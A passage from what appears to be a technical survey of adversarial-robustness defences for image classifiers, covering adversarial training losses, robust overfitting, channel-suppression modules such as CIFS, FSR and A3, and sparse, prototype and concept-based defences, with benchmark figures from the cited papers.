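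MemLoss, by Mahdi and colleagues, reuses attacked images that ordinary adversarial training discards. They observed in a small two-dimensional example that a network can adapt to the current attacks and become vulnerable again to those from the previous pass through the data. They therefore keep each image's last attacked version and add a divergence term for it to the TRADES loss. This term is weighted by one minus the probability the network gives the correct class on that old version, so attacks that no longer work count for little. The method needs extra memory but no extra attack. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-18's accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 48.84% to 49.79%, with clean accuracy almost unchanged. On CIFAR-100, robust accuracy rose from 21.98% to 24.24% and clean accuracy from 54.26% to 56.81%. Mahdi and colleagues used accuracy on the test images to choose which saved version of each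 network to report, so all these figures are probably a little high.

### Gradient penalties and logit pairing

Input-gradient penalties follow from the min-max objective if one pretends that the loss is a straight line near each image. An ℓ∞ attacker can then raise the loss by the budget times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient, just as with the linear classifier:

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(x+\delta,\,y) \;\approx\; L(x,\,y) + \varepsilon\,\lVert \nabla_x L(x,\,y)\rVert_1$$

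A penalty on the size of the gradient is therefore a form of adversarial training that needs less computation, but its effectiveness depends on how accurate the straight-line approximation is. When Zhang and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with a 2017 version of the penalty, clean accuracy was 95.34% and accuracy under 20-step PGD was 0%. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues obtained much better results on ImageNet with smooth activation functions, which suggests that the earlier failure was due more to the approximation than to the idea of penalising the gradient.

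Adversarial logit pairing resembles the activation-matching penalty described earlier, but it applies to the logits, the class scores before the network turns them into probabilities. It makes an attacked version of each image with PGD, combines the ordinary losses on the clean and attacked versions, and adds a penalty for the distance between their logits. TRADES also pulls the two outputs together, but it makes its attacked images by maximising the same divergence that it penalises, whereas logit pairing makes them by maximising the classification loss. Logit pairing has no proof that its penalty bounds the error, and stronger attacks later broke it.

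### Robust overfitting

In ordinary training, letting a network train for longer usually does little harm. In adversarial training, accuracy on attacked test images often peaks soon after the first cut in the learning rate (the size of the weight updates) and then declines, while accuracy on attacked training images keeps rising. Rice, Wong and Kolter drew attention to this effect, called robust overfitting, in *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2020).

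In *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) compared the best and last saved versions of ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10. The table gives test accuracy under 10-step PGD and under APGD, the version of PGD in AutoAttack that adjusts its own step size. BETA is their proposed method.

| Training method | PGD, best | PGD, last | APGD, best | APGD, last |
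|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 46.74% | 39.90% | 44.36% | 42.62% |
| TRADES | 47.85% | 42.31% | 43.34% | 41.33% |
| MART | 49.08% | 41.12% | 45.00% | 42.90% |
| BETA, 10 steps | 45.67% | 45.39% | 44.32% | 44.12% |

Under PGD, plain adversarial training loses almost seven points of accuracy between its best and last versions, although its clean accuracy falls by only half a point. The exact size of the loss is uncertain because two of the last versions have higher accuracy under APGD than under PGD, which shouldn't happen if APGD is the stronger attack.

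Early stopping avoids most of the damage from overfitting. The trainer sets aside some images, attacks them at regular intervals during training, and keeps the weights that did best on them. This works because the network learns patterns that hold for new images early on, and later lowers its training loss by memorising details of particular training images. Early stopping doesn't remove the cause of the memorisation, which researchers disagree about.

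### The surrogate-loss objection

Robey and colleagues blame the cross-entropy that the attacker maximises during training. Cross-entropy is a smooth surrogate for the error rate, which the trainer wants to reduce. When suitably scaled, it is an upper bound on the error, so the defender can limit the error by minimising it. But an attacker who raises this bound does not necessarily raise the error.

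Suppose there are ten classes and an attacker can make the network produce either of two outputs. In the first, the correct class has a probability of 0.11, one rival has 0.09 and the other eight have 0.10 each. In the second, the correct class has 0.49 and a single rival has 0.51. The first output has the higher cross-entropy, 2.21 compared with 0.71, but only the second is a misclassification. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy therefore picks the first output and misses the adversarial example, so the network trains on an image it already classifies correctly.

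Robey and colleagues go too far in concluding that the usual objective gives no guarantee of robustness. If the attacker could find the true maximum of the cross-entropy, a low value would still rule out every adversarial example, for the reason given at the start of this section. In the example, the maximum is at least 2.21, which is far too high to guarantee anything. The objection therefore matters for images whose worst-case loss stays high, and CIFAR-10 has many such images.

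Their solution is to give the two sides different objectives. For each wrong class *j*, the attacker maximises the margin by which its score exceeds that of the correct class *y*:

$$\max_{j \ne y}\; \max_{\delta \in B}\; \big(z_j(x+\delta) - z_y(x+\delta)\big)$$

where *z* is the list of class scores. If the largest margin is positive, the attacker has found an adversarial example. If the true maximum is negative, none exists. The defender then minimises cross-entropy on the image with the largest margin. One side's gain is no longer exactly the other's loss, so the game is not zero-sum. Robey and colleagues call the attack BETA, for "best targeted attack". It needs a separate search for every wrong class, which means nine per image on CIFAR-10 and 999 on ImageNet.

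BETA worked well as a test of robustness. On nine networks from the RobustBench leaderboard, a 30-step version gave accuracies within 0.17 points of those from full AutoAttack. But the targeted version of APGD, which is already part of AutoAttack, came at least as close with the same number of steps.

Training against BETA, which corrects the attacker's objective, almost eliminated robust overfitting, as the last row of the table shows, but it hardly changed the best result. Its best network scored 44.32% under APGD, compared with 44.36% for plain adversarial training with early stopping. Its clean accuracy was 1.7 points higher. With 20 attack steps, its robust accuracy rose to 45.27%, but plain adversarial training used fewer steps.

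### Unlearnable images and robust teachers

Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, instead attribute robust overfitting to training images that a network can't learn to classify robustly. They trained 60 networks of each of four architectures, using six kinds of adversarial training and ten random seeds, and stopped each one at its peak. Some of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images fooled all 60 networks of an architecture. There were 8,979 of these "unlearnable" images for the small MobileNet-V2, 5,217 for ResNet-18 and 1,559 for WRN-34-10, a wide residual network with 34 layers and ten times the usual width. Since larger networks can learn many of these images, the problem is that smaller networks can't represent whatever identifies them robustly, not that the images are faulty. When Lee and Chung replaced up to 20% of a set of learnable images with unlearnable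 ones, overfitting grew worse as the share increased.

They then prove how this could happen in a simplified two-layer network. Some training images carry a robust pattern that the network can represent, and a few carry one that it can't. Adversarial training learns the first pattern quickly, after which those images contribute almost nothing to the gradient. The remaining images keep changing the weights, and the network can fit them only by memorising the random noise in each one. This creates directions that an attacker can use even on images with the learnable pattern. Robust error then stays near 50%, no better than guessing between two classes, whereas it goes to zero if the unlearnable images are removed.

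The theory also explains a surprising result in adversarial distillation, a form of adversarial training in which a small "student" network learns to match the probabilities given by a robust "teacher" instead of the plain labels. Across a range of public robust networks, Lee and Chung found that more robust teachers tended to produce less robust students. A very capable teacher is confident about images that the student can't learn, so its probabilities act much like plain labels and lead to the same memorisation. A teacher that is uncertain about those images puts little pressure on the student to fit them.

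Lee and Chung tested this with two teachers and five distillation methods. They measured each teacher's uncertainty by the entropy of its predictions on the unlearnable images. For ten classes, entropy ranges from 0, when the teacher is completely confident in one class, to about 2.3, when it gives every class equal probability.

| Average over five methods | Confident teacher | Uncertain teacher |
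|---|---|---|
| Teacher's entropy | 0.059 | 1.882 |
| Student's clean accuracy | 84.33% | 85.10% |
| Student's accuracy under AutoAttack | 40.68% | 50.59% |
| Fall from peak robust accuracy | 7.23 points | 0.53 points |

Changing the teacher made a difference of almost ten points, more than changing the distillation method did with either teacher. The two teachers differ in more than their entropy, but entropy also predicted the student's robustness across the wider range of teachers.

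These results suggest that a wrong surrogate is not the whole cause of robust overfitting, because overfitting almost disappeared when the teacher was uncertain, even though the distillation methods stay within the usual min-max framework. Both explanations may still be partly right, since a better attacker objective and softer labels could each reduce the pressure to memorise. Training against BETA on sets with different shares of unlearnable images would help to separate the two explanations, but nobody has done this yet.

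### Where the progress came from

The most robust CIFAR-10 network in Bunzel's 2026 comparison reached 75.28% robust accuracy at a budget of 8/255, about 30 points above the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues reported in 2017. RobustBench ranks defences of every kind together, so this is the best result for the whole field and not necessarily the best from changing the loss alone. In the 2024 comparison by Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, adversarial training with three-step PGD had the highest robust accuracy on ImageNet, 56% at 4/255.

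New losses account for a small part of the rise in robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. The table lists AutoAttack results at 8/255 collected by Wang and Liu and by Robey and colleagues. Besides their own work, it includes networks from Gowal and colleagues' *Improving Robustness Using Generated Data* (2021) and from Wang and colleagues (2023), a different group from Wang and Liu.

| Training | Layers and width | Robust accuracy |
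|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training, with averaged weights | 34, ×10 | 52.65% |
| RPAT combined with other improvements (Wang and Liu) | 34, ×10 | 54.97% |
| Gowal and colleagues | 28, ×10 | 63.44% |
| Gowal and colleagues | 70, ×16 | 66.11% |
| Wang and colleagues | 28, ×10 | 67.31% |
| Wang and colleagues | 70, ×16 | 70.69% |

The first row uses the original loss on the same kind of network that Mądry and colleagues trained. Its only important addition is using a running average of the weights from training instead of the final weights. It scores almost seven points higher than their network did, even though it was tested against a stronger attack. The best method in Wang and Liu's comparison adds only another 2.3 points. In comparisons on ResNet-18, the best variant similarly scores two to four points higher than plain adversarial training.

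The largest gain in robustness comes with extra training images. Gowal and colleagues' smaller network, trained on both real images and images from a generative model, is 8.5 points more robust than the network above it in the table, despite having fewer layers. Judging by its name, one of their larger networks, which Lee and Chung used as the confident teacher, was trained on 100 million generated images, or 2,000 for every real one in the training set. Other training details also differ, so the extra images may not account for all 8.5 points.

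The larger network scores about three points higher in each of the two pairs that differ in size, and Wang and Liu's method gained four points when they moved from an 18-layer network to the wide one. The effect of compute is harder to separate because larger networks and more images both require more of it, and the attack multiplies the computation needed for every pass through the data.

As a rough estimate, new losses contributed two to four of the 25 points gained from 2017 to 2023. Better training procedures contributed perhaps seven, and data, size and compute contributed most of the rest. The largest networks do not always use the newer losses. According to *A Guide to Robust Generalization*, plain adversarial training is still preferred at the largest scale, where TRADES has the disadvantage of keeping the results for both the clean and the attacked image in memory.

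## Defences that suppress or rescale channels and neurons

Adversarial training lowers the loss on attacked images but doesn't specify which channels the network should rely on. Other defences target specific channels. Their designers compared a network's activations on clean and attacked images, found that attacks excite channels that count against the correct class, and built components to reduce those activations.

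### How an attack changes a network's channels

In *CIFS*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2021) measured the effect in the 512 channels of ResNet-18's last convolutional layer on CIFAR-10. The network averages each channel over the image, then computes each class's score as a weighted sum of these averages. An active channel therefore raises the score for "cat" if its weight for that class is positive and lowers it if the weight is negative. Yan and colleagues sorted the channels by their weight for a class and plotted each channel's average activation over all test images of that class, before and after a 20-step PGD attack. They also counted how often each channel was active, meaning that its activation exceeded 1% of the largest magnitude.

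In a normally trained network, whose accuracy under attack was 0%, clean images strongly activated the channels with positive weights for the correct class, while attacked images tended to activate those with negative weights. In an adversarially trained network, whose accuracy under attack was 46.6%, the clean and attacked profiles were much closer, but about 150 channels with negative weights were still far more active on attacked images. This network's accuracy under attack was 69.0% on cars, where the most active channels were generally the ones with the largest weights, but 16.7% on cats, where the most active channels ranked between about 26th and 125th by weight.

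As with the linear classifier, an attack can lower the score only by reducing activations in channels with positive weights or increasing them in channels with negative weights. This explains part of the result, but not why the change is spread over so many channels or why adversarial training removes only some of it.

In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Channel-wise Activation Suppressing*, Bai, Zeng and colleagues (2021) report that adversarial images activate channels more strongly and more evenly than clean images do. Adversarial training corrects the difference in strength but not the difference in evenness.

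A later measurement suggests that increased activity in harmful channels matters more than reduced activity in helpful ones. In *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense*, Kulkarni and Weng (2024) identified the neurons most important to each class in five adversarially trained networks, counting each channel as one neuron. When 50-step PGD succeeded, activity in the correct class's neurons fell by 33% on average, and activity in the wrongly predicted class's neurons rose by 33%. Other neurons barely changed. When the attack failed, activity in the correct class's neurons fell even more, by 48%, but activity in the other classes' neurons did not rise on average. The results varied widely between networks, with the fall in the correct class's neurons ranging from 18% to 63% in successful attacks.

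### Denoising and hard selection

Feature denoising, which Xie and colleagues introduced in 2019, treats the effect of an attack as noise. A perturbation too small to see in the pixels can grow from layer to layer until it produces activity in parts of the image that contain nothing relevant. A denoising block replaces the activation at each position with a weighted average over all positions, giving more weight to similar ones. A small convolution then mixes the channels, and the block adds the result to its original input to preserve useful detail. The network trains on attacked images with the blocks in place. The method passes the deployment test because the blocks stay in the network after training, but it fails the identification test because they process every channel the same way, without identifying which ones are harmful.

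Hard selection sets some activations to zero. Stochastic activation pruning, which Dhillon and colleagues proposed in 2018, draws channels at random, with probabilities proportional to their magnitudes, and zeroes any that it never draws. If four channels have magnitudes of 4, 3, 2 and 1 and the method makes four draws, the strongest channel survives 87% of the time and the weakest 34%. The method divides each surviving channel by its probability of surviving, which keeps the channel's average output the same. It needs no training, so a defender can add it to an already trained network.

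*k*-winners-take-all, which Xiao, Zhong and Zheng proposed in 2020, keeps the *k* largest activations in a layer and sets the rest to zero. With *k* = 2, the four channels become 4, 3, 0 and 0. This rule replaces the network's usual activation function, so the network has to be trained with it in place.

Both methods treat large activations as reliable. If attacks work by making harmful channels large, the methods will keep exactly those channels. Both methods also disrupt gradients, because pruning gives a different gradient on each run and *k*-winners-take-all makes the output jump. For example, if two channels are kept and the second and third largest are 2.51 and 2.49, a tiny change to the image can reverse their order, deleting one and restoring the other. Stronger attacks later broke both methods.

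### Learned channel weights

Bai and colleagues' channel-wise activation suppressing (CAS) learns which channels matter for each class. It attaches a small classifier to an intermediate layer, with one weight for each pair of channel and class. During training, CAS multiplies each channel by its weight for the correct class. At test time the correct class is unknown, so CAS uses the weights for the class the small classifier predicts. An additional cross-entropy term trains the small classifier, alongside adversarial training of the whole network.

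The small classifier in a CAS module gives the attacker a second target, since fooling it makes the module apply the wrong weights. Yan and colleagues tested a CAS network with 20-step PGD directed at different combinations of the final and module predictions. When PGD attacked only the final prediction, accuracy was 88.45%, higher than the 86.73% on clean images, a clear symptom of gradient masking. When it attacked only one CAS module's prediction, accuracy fell to 45.29%, slightly below the 46.62% of an adversarially trained network without CAS.

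Their own method, channel-wise importance-based feature selection (CIFS), works out the importance of each channel separately for every image. A small "probe" network first predicts the class from the layer's activations. The module then calculates how much the sum of the probe's two highest class scores would change if every activation in channel *c* rose slightly. This rate of change, *g_c*, is the channel's relevance. Finally, the module converts relevances into multipliers that are never negative:

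$$m_c = \frac{e^{g_c}}{\sum_j e^{g_j}}$$

The channels with the highest relevance get the largest multipliers. Another version uses a steep S-shaped function, which gives a multiplier of about 0.05 for a relevance of −0.3 and 0.95 for a relevance of +0.3. In Yan and colleagues' tests under 20-step PGD, the S-shaped function raised accuracy from 46.64% to 49.87%, and the formula above raised it to 51.23%.

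The module uses a probe to measure relevance. It could in principle use the network's own later layers instead, but training would then have to differentiate through a derivative, and modules in several layers would compound the problem. The probe requires an extra loss term to keep its predictions accurate.

Using the probe's top two classes, instead of only the top one, protects against mistakes by the probe. An adversarially trained ResNet-18 ranked the correct class first on 46.62% of images under 20-step PGD, but in the top two on 71.71%. When only the top class was used, every image that fooled the probe also fooled the whole network. When the top two were used, an attack on the probes alone left the module's own prediction correct on 48.72% of images and the final prediction correct on 54.96%.

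Much of the benefit of CIFS seems to come from reducing robust overfitting. At the end of training, CIFS raised ResNet-18's accuracy under 100-step PGD from 44.72% to 48.70%. But the best saved versions of the network scored 49.76% with CIFS and 49.47% without it, so early stopping alone would have provided most of the gain. On a wider network, the best versions scored 52.03% with CIFS and 54.17% without it. Yan and colleagues suggest that deactivating redundant channels limits the network's capacity, which would explain both the reduced overfitting and the lower peak accuracy on the wider network.

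### Separating and repairing fragile activations

CAS and CIFS multiply a whole channel by one number, even if an attack has affected only part of it. *Improving robustness of convolutional neural networks using element-wise activation scaling* (2023) addresses this by scaling each activation separately. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2023), in *Feature Separation and Recalibration for Adversarial Robustness*, also work on single activations, but they try to repair the fragile ones. They draw on the finding by Ilyas and colleagues that non-robust features carry real information about the label. If the same is true of fragile activations, deleting them discards useful information.

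Their module, FSR, first runs a three-layer network that gives each activation a robustness score *r*. It turns the score into a mask value between 0 and 1, which one can write as

$$m = \mathrm{sigmoid}\left(\frac{r + g_1 - g_2}{\tau}\right)$$

The random numbers *g*₁ and *g*₂ vary the mask during training, but at test time they are equal and cancel out. With *τ* = 0.1, the setting Kim and colleagues used, a score of 0.5 gives a mask value of 0.993 and a score of −0.5 gives 0.007. The mask is therefore nearly binary but still has a usable gradient.

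The mask splits the layer's activations *f* into a robust part, *mf*, and a fragile part, (1 − *m*)*f*. A second network *R* takes the fragile part and produces a correction for it. The module then adds the two parts back together:

$$\tilde f = mf + (1-m)f + (1-m)\,R\big((1-m)f\big) = f + (1-m)\,R\big((1-m)f\big)$$

The simplified form on the right shows that FSR keeps all the original activations and adds a correction, mostly where the mask has marked them as fragile. Suppose an activation of 2.0 has a mask value of 0.1 and *R* outputs a correction of −1.5. The result is 2.0 − 0.9 × 1.5 = 0.65. If the mask value were 0.95, the activation would fall only to about 1.93.

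Two extra losses train these components, both using an auxiliary classifier. The separation loss, which trains the mask, is low when the classifier predicts the correct class from the robust part and the most likely wrong class from the fragile part. The recalibration loss, which trains *R*, is low when the classifier predicts the correct class from the repaired part. Everything trains together on attacked images, with plain adversarial training, TRADES or MART as the main loss.

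Adding FSR to plain adversarial training reduced clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 85.02% to 81.46%. Kim and colleagues explain that a clean image has no manipulated activations to find, so the module may alter useful ones. The effect depends on the data and the training loss, and clean accuracy rose slightly with MART.

Separating and repairing features also works when they are divided in other ways, such as by frequency. Attacks tend to disturb high-frequency features, which represent fine detail, and some defences filter these out. *Mitigating Low-Frequency Bias* (2024) instead passes them through a small convolutional network and adds them back to the low-frequency features. *Reliable Disentanglement Multi-view Learning Against View Adversarial Attacks* (2025) separates and repairs features in models that combine several views of the same object.

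### Scaling in both directions

Gonçalves and colleagues also used a learned mask in their module, A3, but replaced the repair network with a fixed formula. They took the idea from methods for detecting inputs unlike the training data, which work better when activations are suitably rescaled. A3 first averages each channel over the image and multiplies the list of averages by a learned matrix. It then converts the results into a mask using FSR's sigmoid formula, but with one value *m_c* per channel.

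Let *a_c* be the magnitude of channel *c*, the sum of the absolute values of its activations. The module computes the total magnitude, the magnitude of the masked channels, and a factor that compares them:

$$s_1 = \sum_c a_c \qquad s_2 = \sum_c m_c\,a_c \qquad f_m = \frac{\ln(1+s_2)}{\ln(1+s_1)}$$

The scale for each channel is *f_m* if the mask selects it and 1 − *f_m* if not:

$$\mathrm{Scale}_c = f_m\,m_c + (1-f_m)(1-m_c)$$

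The module can then either attenuate or amplify the original activations *z*:

$$z_{\text{att}} = z\,(1-\mathrm{Scale}) \qquad z_{\text{amp}} = z\,(1+\mathrm{Scale})$$

If four channels have magnitudes of 4, 3, 2 and 1 and the mask selects the first two, then *s*₁ = 10 and *s*₂ = 7, so *f_m* = ln 8 / ln 11 ≈ 0.87. When the module attenuates, the masked channels keep 13% of their value and the others keep 87%.

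| | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 3 | Channel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Original magnitude | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Attenuated | 0.53 | 0.40 | 1.73 | 0.87 |
| Amplified | 7.47 | 5.60 | 2.27 | 1.13 |

Attenuation makes the two strongest channels the weakest, while amplification widens their lead. The deployed network uses only the attenuated version.

The mask only divides the channels into two groups, and their magnitudes determine which group loses more. If the mask selected only the fourth channel, *f_m* would be ln 2 / ln 11 ≈ 0.29, so that channel would keep 71% of its value and the other three would keep only 29% of theirs. The masked group loses more whenever 1 + *s*₂ is greater than the square root of 1 + *s*₁. In a layer with a total magnitude of 1,000, this happens when the masked group has a little over 3% of the total. With a plain ratio, *s*₂/*s*₁, the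 threshold would be half.

A3 has no loss that labels particular channels as fragile. Instead, the amplified version serves as a bad example during training. The ranking loss is

$$L_{\text{rank}} = \max\big(\mathrm{CE}_{\text{att}}(x+\delta) - \mathrm{CE}_{\text{amp}}(x),\; 0\big)$$

where CE is the cross-entropy for the correct label. It asks the attenuated network to do better on the attacked image than the amplified network does on the clean one. If the two cross-entropies are 0.9 and 0.5, the loss is 0.4. Once the attenuated network is ahead, the loss is zero and stops pushing the two apart. A second, contrastive loss asks for the attenuated network's class scores on an attacked image to resemble its scores on the clean image more than they resemble the amplified ones. Training adds both terms to the chosen adversarial training loss.

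The learned mask seems to find channels that the network does not need. In a trained network, deleting the masked channels left clean accuracy at 85.04%, while keeping only those channels reduced it to 32.40%. Training with A3 also changes the activations that reach the module. Even before scaling, the average activation strengths had a separate low peak only for attacked images. This is consistent with the network keeping most of its gain after Gonçalves and colleagues switched the module off.

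### Masking neurons at test time

Kulkarni and Weng's defence works on an already trained network. Before deployment, it ranks the neurons in the second-to-last layer by their importance to each class. One method deletes each neuron in turn and measures how far the class's average score falls, which took 28 minutes for 512 neurons. Another method took two minutes and uses CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a piece of text. It ranks a neuron highly for "cat" if the neuron tends to be active on the images that CLIP matches most closely with that word.

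At test time, the network processes each image twice. The first pass adds a little random noise to the image and predicts a class. The second pass uses the image without noise and keeps only the neurons that matter most to the predicted class, which is 50 out of 512 for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

The defence is vulnerable because it relies on the network's first prediction. An attacker can reuse an image that fools the original network, so that the defence keeps the neurons of the wrong class. Kulkarni and Weng therefore included six attacks of this kind in a set of nine and counted an image as correct only if the network classified it correctly under all nine. On a wide network already trained with a variant of TRADES, accuracy was 56.12% without the defence and 57.88% with the deletion ranking. Masking alone gave 56.12% and noise alone gave 56.14%, so neither helped much without the other.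 Random masks were no better than no masks, which suggests that the ranking contributes to the small gain.

In *Less is More*, Ozfatura, Hameed and colleagues (2021) choose neurons by their stability instead of their importance to a class. They first tried an idealised version that compared the activations on the clean and attacked images and deleted the 50 that had changed most. A network trained with these masks scored 81.63% under 20-step PGD, compared with 47.33% for plain adversarial training. This version isn't a usable defence because it requires the clean image, and the choice of deleted neurons may also reveal information about that image.

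The practical version of the defence searches near the input for an image that produces less total activation, then deletes the neurons whose activations differ most between the two images. Its accuracy was 82.15% on clean images and 63.4% under 20-step PGD. PGD is a weak test for this kind of defence because an adaptive attacker would also try to manipulate the search.

### Should a defence discard fragile activations or repair them?

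Several experiments support the argument for repair. When Kim and colleagues passed only the fragile part of FSR's activations to the rest of the network, accuracy under four attacks was 33.11%, well above the 10% expected from guessing, although training had encouraged this part to point to a wrong class. After repair, the same part alone gave 46.93%. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *FACM*, similarly argue that intermediate layers often retain enough information to identify the correct class after the final layer has failed. Their argument assumes that attacks make changes only just large enough to fool the final layer, so an attacker who also targeted the intermediate layers could weaken it.

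Ozfatura and colleagues found that deleting unstable activations can do harm. When they applied their idealised mask to an adversarially trained network that had never seen it, accuracy under attack fell from 47.33% to 39.3%, while clean accuracy barely changed. The network had apparently learned to use those activations on attacked images. But a network trained with the mask was much more accurate, which shows that a network can learn to do without them. Kulkarni and Weng's defence deletes about 90% of the neurons in a layer, yet it slightly improves robustness with almost no loss of clean accuracy.

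Comparisons within a single module don't settle whether it is better to delete fragile activations or repair them. Removing the repair stage from FSR lowered accuracy under AutoAttack by about 1.5 points, but it also removed a three-layer network. Gonçalves and colleagues also object that repair networks mostly add parameters with no clear role. In A3, deleting the masked channels scored 0.7 points lower than attenuating them, but the later layers had learned to work with attenuated channels. A fairer test would train two modules of the same size on the same loss, one that deletes fragile activations and one that repairs them.

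### Cost, compatibility and reliance on adversarial training

Most of these modules add little computation or training time. A3 adds 0.27 million parameters, nearly all in the matrix that produces the mask, to ResNet-18's 11.17 million, and increases computation by about 0.4%. FSR adds 1.26 million parameters and lengthens a training epoch from 114 to 120 seconds, while CIFS lengthens an epoch from 166 to 172 seconds. Kulkarni and Weng's defence requires no extra training but doubles the time to classify an image.

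The modules' designers also present them as compatible with any training loss, and A3 and FSR improved robustness with plain adversarial training, TRADES and MART on CIFAR-10. CIFS is less flexible. When Yan and colleagues combined it with TRADES, accuracy under 100-step PGD fell from 48.83% to 43.65%. In Gonçalves and colleagues' later comparison on the same architecture, adding CIFS to TRADES made almost no difference to accuracy under that attack.

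Another advantage is that a defender can inspect what a module does. The mask shows which channels the network turned down for a particular image, and heat maps can show where in the image those channels respond. In a picture of an aeroplane, A3's amplified version emphasised the sky, while its attenuated version emphasised the aeroplane. But this doesn't explain why suppressing particular channels helps, and Yan and colleagues acknowledge that they can offer only an intuitive explanation.

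These modules do not replace adversarial training. Denoising blocks, CAS, CIFS, FSR and A3 all learn from attacked images, and Kulkarni and Weng defended networks that had already undergone some form of adversarial training. In Yan and colleagues' experiments, a ResNet-18 with adversarial training alone reached about nine-tenths of the accuracy under 20-step PGD that it reached with both adversarial training and CIFS.

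## Defences that use concepts and sparse dictionaries

A module that rescales channels leaves the network's activations mixed and hard to interpret. Other defences rewrite those activations, or the image itself, as a few meaningful features, and the network bases its prediction on these. This is intended to leave an attack fewer usable directions. For example, it should be harder to make a bird classifier detect a black wing on a white bird than to change 512 channels slightly.

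### How a sparse dictionary could block an attack

A sparse autoencoder learns such a rewriting from examples, without labels. It encodes a layer's activations *h* as a much longer list *z*, then decodes *z* to get back an approximation of *h*:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}) \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each column of *W*_dec is a direction in activation space, and together the columns form the dictionary. Each entry of *z* is the amount of one direction in the mixture. In language models, *z* is typically 16 times as long as *h*. Training minimises

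$$\lVert h-\hat h\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second is the sum of the absolute values of the entries in *z*, and it pushes most entries to zero. The sparsity level L0 is the number of nonzero entries, so *z* = (0, 0, 3, 0, 0.5, 0) has an L0 of 2. L0 has no useful gradient, so *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models* (Stevens, Chao and colleagues, 2025) trains with the sum and uses L0 only to choose between trained autoencoders. Some sparse autoencoders instead keep only the *k* largest entries, which is the *k*-winners-take-all rule applied to a dictionary.

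The zeros might stop an attack. Suppose an attack raises 1,000 inactive entries by 0.01 each, and each entry has a weight of 0.1 towards the wrong class. Without a threshold, that class's score would rise by 1. If each entry starts at least 0.05 below its threshold, they all stay at zero and the attack has no effect. But the attacker can instead push a few entries over their thresholds or change entries that are already active, and the decoder passes those changes on in full.

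Sparsity also doesn't make a feature robust. In the earlier example of cats and lorries, a dictionary might recover fur and the nameless pixel pattern as separate entries, but the attacker could still change the pixel pattern just as much.

### Sparse components of the image

The simplest defence of this kind transforms the pixels before they reach the network. Principal component analysis (PCA) replaces an image with a limited number of weighted sums of its pixels, chosen to preserve as much variation between images as possible. Ordinary PCA gives most pixels some weight in every sum, whereas sparse PCA sets most of the weights to zero. In *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*, Steunou, Druilhe and Saue (2025) kept only about 5% of the weights on MNIST.

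If *W* holds the component weights and a linear classifier with weights *u* acts on the components, the combined classifier gives the pixels weights *W*ᵀ*u*. The certificate for the linear classifier at the start of the report therefore still applies, and an ℓ∞ attacker with budget *ε* can change the score by at most *ε*‖*W*ᵀ*u*‖₁.

Sparsity reduces the influence of an ℓ∞ attacker, which depends on the sum of the absolute values of a component's weights. A component of length 1 spread evenly over all 784 pixels of an MNIST image has weights of 1/28, and their absolute values add up to 28. If the component is concentrated evenly on 39 pixels instead, its weights are about 0.16 and their absolute values add up to 6.2, so the attacker loses more than three-quarters of its influence. Sparsity doesn't reduce an ℓ2 attacker's influence, which depends only on the component's length. The smaller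 ℓ∞ influence helps only if the image's own score doesn't shrink just as much, and Steunou and colleagues acknowledge that the theory can't guarantee this.

They tested the idea with a small nonlinear network that took the components as input. On MNIST, under FGSM at a budget of 0.1, accuracy stayed above 95% with sparse PCA and fell below 80% with ordinary PCA. At 0.2, it was around 70% with sparse PCA and close to chance with ordinary PCA. The advantage of sparse PCA was smaller under ℓ2 attacks on MNIST, as expected from the calculation, and only slight under Square Attack. Results were similar on greyscale images of aeroplanes and frogs.

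The only comparison was with ordinary PCA, a weak baseline. The MNIST network that Croce and Hein tested had a *proven* robust accuracy of over 93% at a budget of 0.3.

### Prototypes

A prototype classifier compares parts of an image with parts it has learned from training images. ProtoPNet, the best-known example, divides the image's feature map into patches and measures how close each patch is to each stored prototype, such as the beak of a particular species. Close matches to a class's own prototypes raise that class's score, and close matches to other classes' prototypes lower it. Because the classification is based on these similarities, a person can look up which parts matched.

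Matching image parts to prototypes gave no protection in Nakka and Salzmann's tests in *Towards Robust Fine-grained Recognition by Maximal Separation of Discriminative Features*. On photographs of 200 bird species, the accuracy of a ProtoPNet built on the VGG-16 network fell from 69.0% on clean images to 0.0% under 10-step PGD at 8/255. The attacked images often matched the wrong part, such as a wing matched to a beak, or matched a prototype that showed only background water. ProtoPNet measures a match as a distance between activations, which the attacker can change.

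Nakka and Salzmann added an attention map, which reduces the influence of the background, and two loss terms. One term pulls important patches towards the nearest prototype of their own class, and the other pushes them away from the prototypes of other classes. Accuracy rose to 30.1% under PGD and to 73.2% on clean images. With the attention map alone, accuracy under PGD was only 13.8%, so over half of the gain came from the loss terms.

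However, adversarial images made on a separate VGG-16 network reduced the defended network's accuracy to 15.4%. An attacker who can't see the network shouldn't do better than one who can, so the 30.1% accuracy under direct attack is probably partly due to gradient masking. The same transferred images reduced the original ProtoPNet's accuracy to 22.9%. The gain was more believable when both networks also had one-step adversarial training. Accuracy under PGD was then 28.6% with the new parts and 10.3% without them, and transferred attacks were weaker than direct ones, as expected.

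### Concept bottlenecks

A concept-bottleneck model uses features that people have named in advance. One part of the network, *g*, turns the image *x* into a score for each concept, such as "black wing". A second part, *f*, predicts the class from those scores alone, so the whole model is *f*(*g*(*x*)). Training needs concept labels as well as class labels. Sequential training fits *g* first and then *f*, while joint training fits both together.

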